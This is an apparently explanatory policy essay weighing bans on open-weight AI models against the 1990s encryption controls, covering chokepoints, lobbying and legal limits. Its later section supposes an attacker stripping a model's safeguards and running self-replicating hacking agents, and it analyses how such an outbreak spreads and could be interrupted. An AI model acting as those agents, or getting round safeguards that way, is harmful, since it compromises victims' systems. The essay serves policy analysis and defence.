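Delaying the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s could help the NSA because the ordinary users who stayed on weak encryption could include its targets, such as foreign officials. Delaying ordinary use of an AI model doesn't have the same benefit. Moving Airbnb's customer service department to another model, for example, makes nobody safer from a deliberate attack. The attacker resembles the smuggler who went out of his way to get PGP, so a ban could suppress nearly all use of a model while leaving most of the danger in place.

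A hosting ban might still stop some attackers. A powerful model helps unskilled people most, and they may also be the easiest to discourage. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two hackers, aged 18 and 20, to prison for breaking into the network of London's transport authority. Their criminal group was known for tricking IT help desks into resetting passwords. Someone who can do that might not know how to rent 14 accelerators anonymously. A ban could also prevent accidents in which a company's own agents cause harm. The value of these benefits depends on how many attackers would give up, which nobody knows.

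The drawbacks of restricting open models are easier to see. According to the congressional report that Uren describes, American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text, though the figure ignores the expense of running an open model privately. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. Cato is a libertarian think tank and could be expected to oppose restrictions, but companies such as Airbnb have practical reasons to value a model they can alter.

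Several writers look for a policy between a ban and no controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips and rented computing are plausible chokepoints because large models are hard to run without them. An article in Just Security proposes that developers assess each model before release, with independent oversight, and give the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers. That would work for American developers. A separate Just Security article says export controls can buy time but are unlikely to succeed once developers worldwide are adapting open models. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about encryption in 1996.

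The companies are more divided than they were in the 1990s, when nearly all of the software industry wanted looser rules. According to Uren, an anonymous source told the news site Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. Those laboratories sell hosted models that compete with open ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, signed a letter against broad restrictions, along with Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations.

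By November 2026 the United States had no general restriction on Chinese open models, though Congress had ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases. Officials had reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. They were also discussing a milder idea, requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

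### A ban after an outbreak

Governments often act after a disaster. Suppose, for example, that someone downloads an open model with 1.05 trillion parameters, removes its safeguards and writes agent code that prompts it to break into computers and install more copies of the agent. The agents spread to thousands of companies. Within weeks, Congress makes it illegal to publish, host or use the model's weights in the United States.

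The effect would depend on how the agents reach the model.

| How the agents reach a model | What the ban would change | Who could interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| They copy the weights to each new machine | Little, since the weights are already out | Owners of the few machines large enough |
| They send requests to servers that run the weights | American hosts would search for the model and remove it | Cloud companies and foreign police |
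| They use a hosted model through stolen accounts | Nothing | The hosted model's provider |

Agents that carried their own weights would spread slowly, because each new copy would need 1.05 terabytes of data and at least seven accelerators, far more than most offices have. Agents that carried only the agent code could spread to ordinary computers as fast as any other malicious program, but they would all depend on servers elsewhere, and closing those servers would stop them. The ban would achieve very little if the servers were in a country that did not cooperate, or if the attacker had spare ones ready. Breaking into computers is already a crime, so American hosts would not need a new law to remove an attacker they had found.

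The ban would mostly restrict people who had nothing to do with the outbreak, including companies using the model for customer service, university researchers and Hugging Face itself. It would not stop the attacker, anyone abroad who had kept a copy, or the agents already running. It also would not cover a developer's test of a closed model, which is how the Hugging Face attack began.

Even willing hosts would have trouble deciding what to delete. They could compare each file's hash with that of the banned weights, but changing a single parameter gives a different hash. Thousands of people might have published altered versions, some that keep most of the original's abilities and others trained for something harmless, such as translating recipes. Cautious hosts would probably remove them all, much as sites that distributed Kerberos in the 1990s removed code that was exempt from export controls.

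The ban would hamper some of the people fighting the outbreak. Investigators would want to run the same model on isolated machines to see how the agents chose their targets and what made them stop. A company under attack might need, as Hugging Face did, a model that would read malicious code without refusing. If it had chosen the banned one, it would have to find another during the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have given leading security firms and researchers access to specialised models through the Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. That would help those firms, but a hospital or small web host is unlikely to have joined.

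Congress could exempt defenders, as the State Department made allowances for banks in the 1990s. An attacker could easily claim a broad exemption for anyone doing security work. A narrow exemption would require officials to approve each applicant. Even the encryption rules of January 2000, which were meant to be quick, allowed 30 days for a review. Hugging Face needed its answers within hours, so officials would have to approve defenders before an outbreak began.
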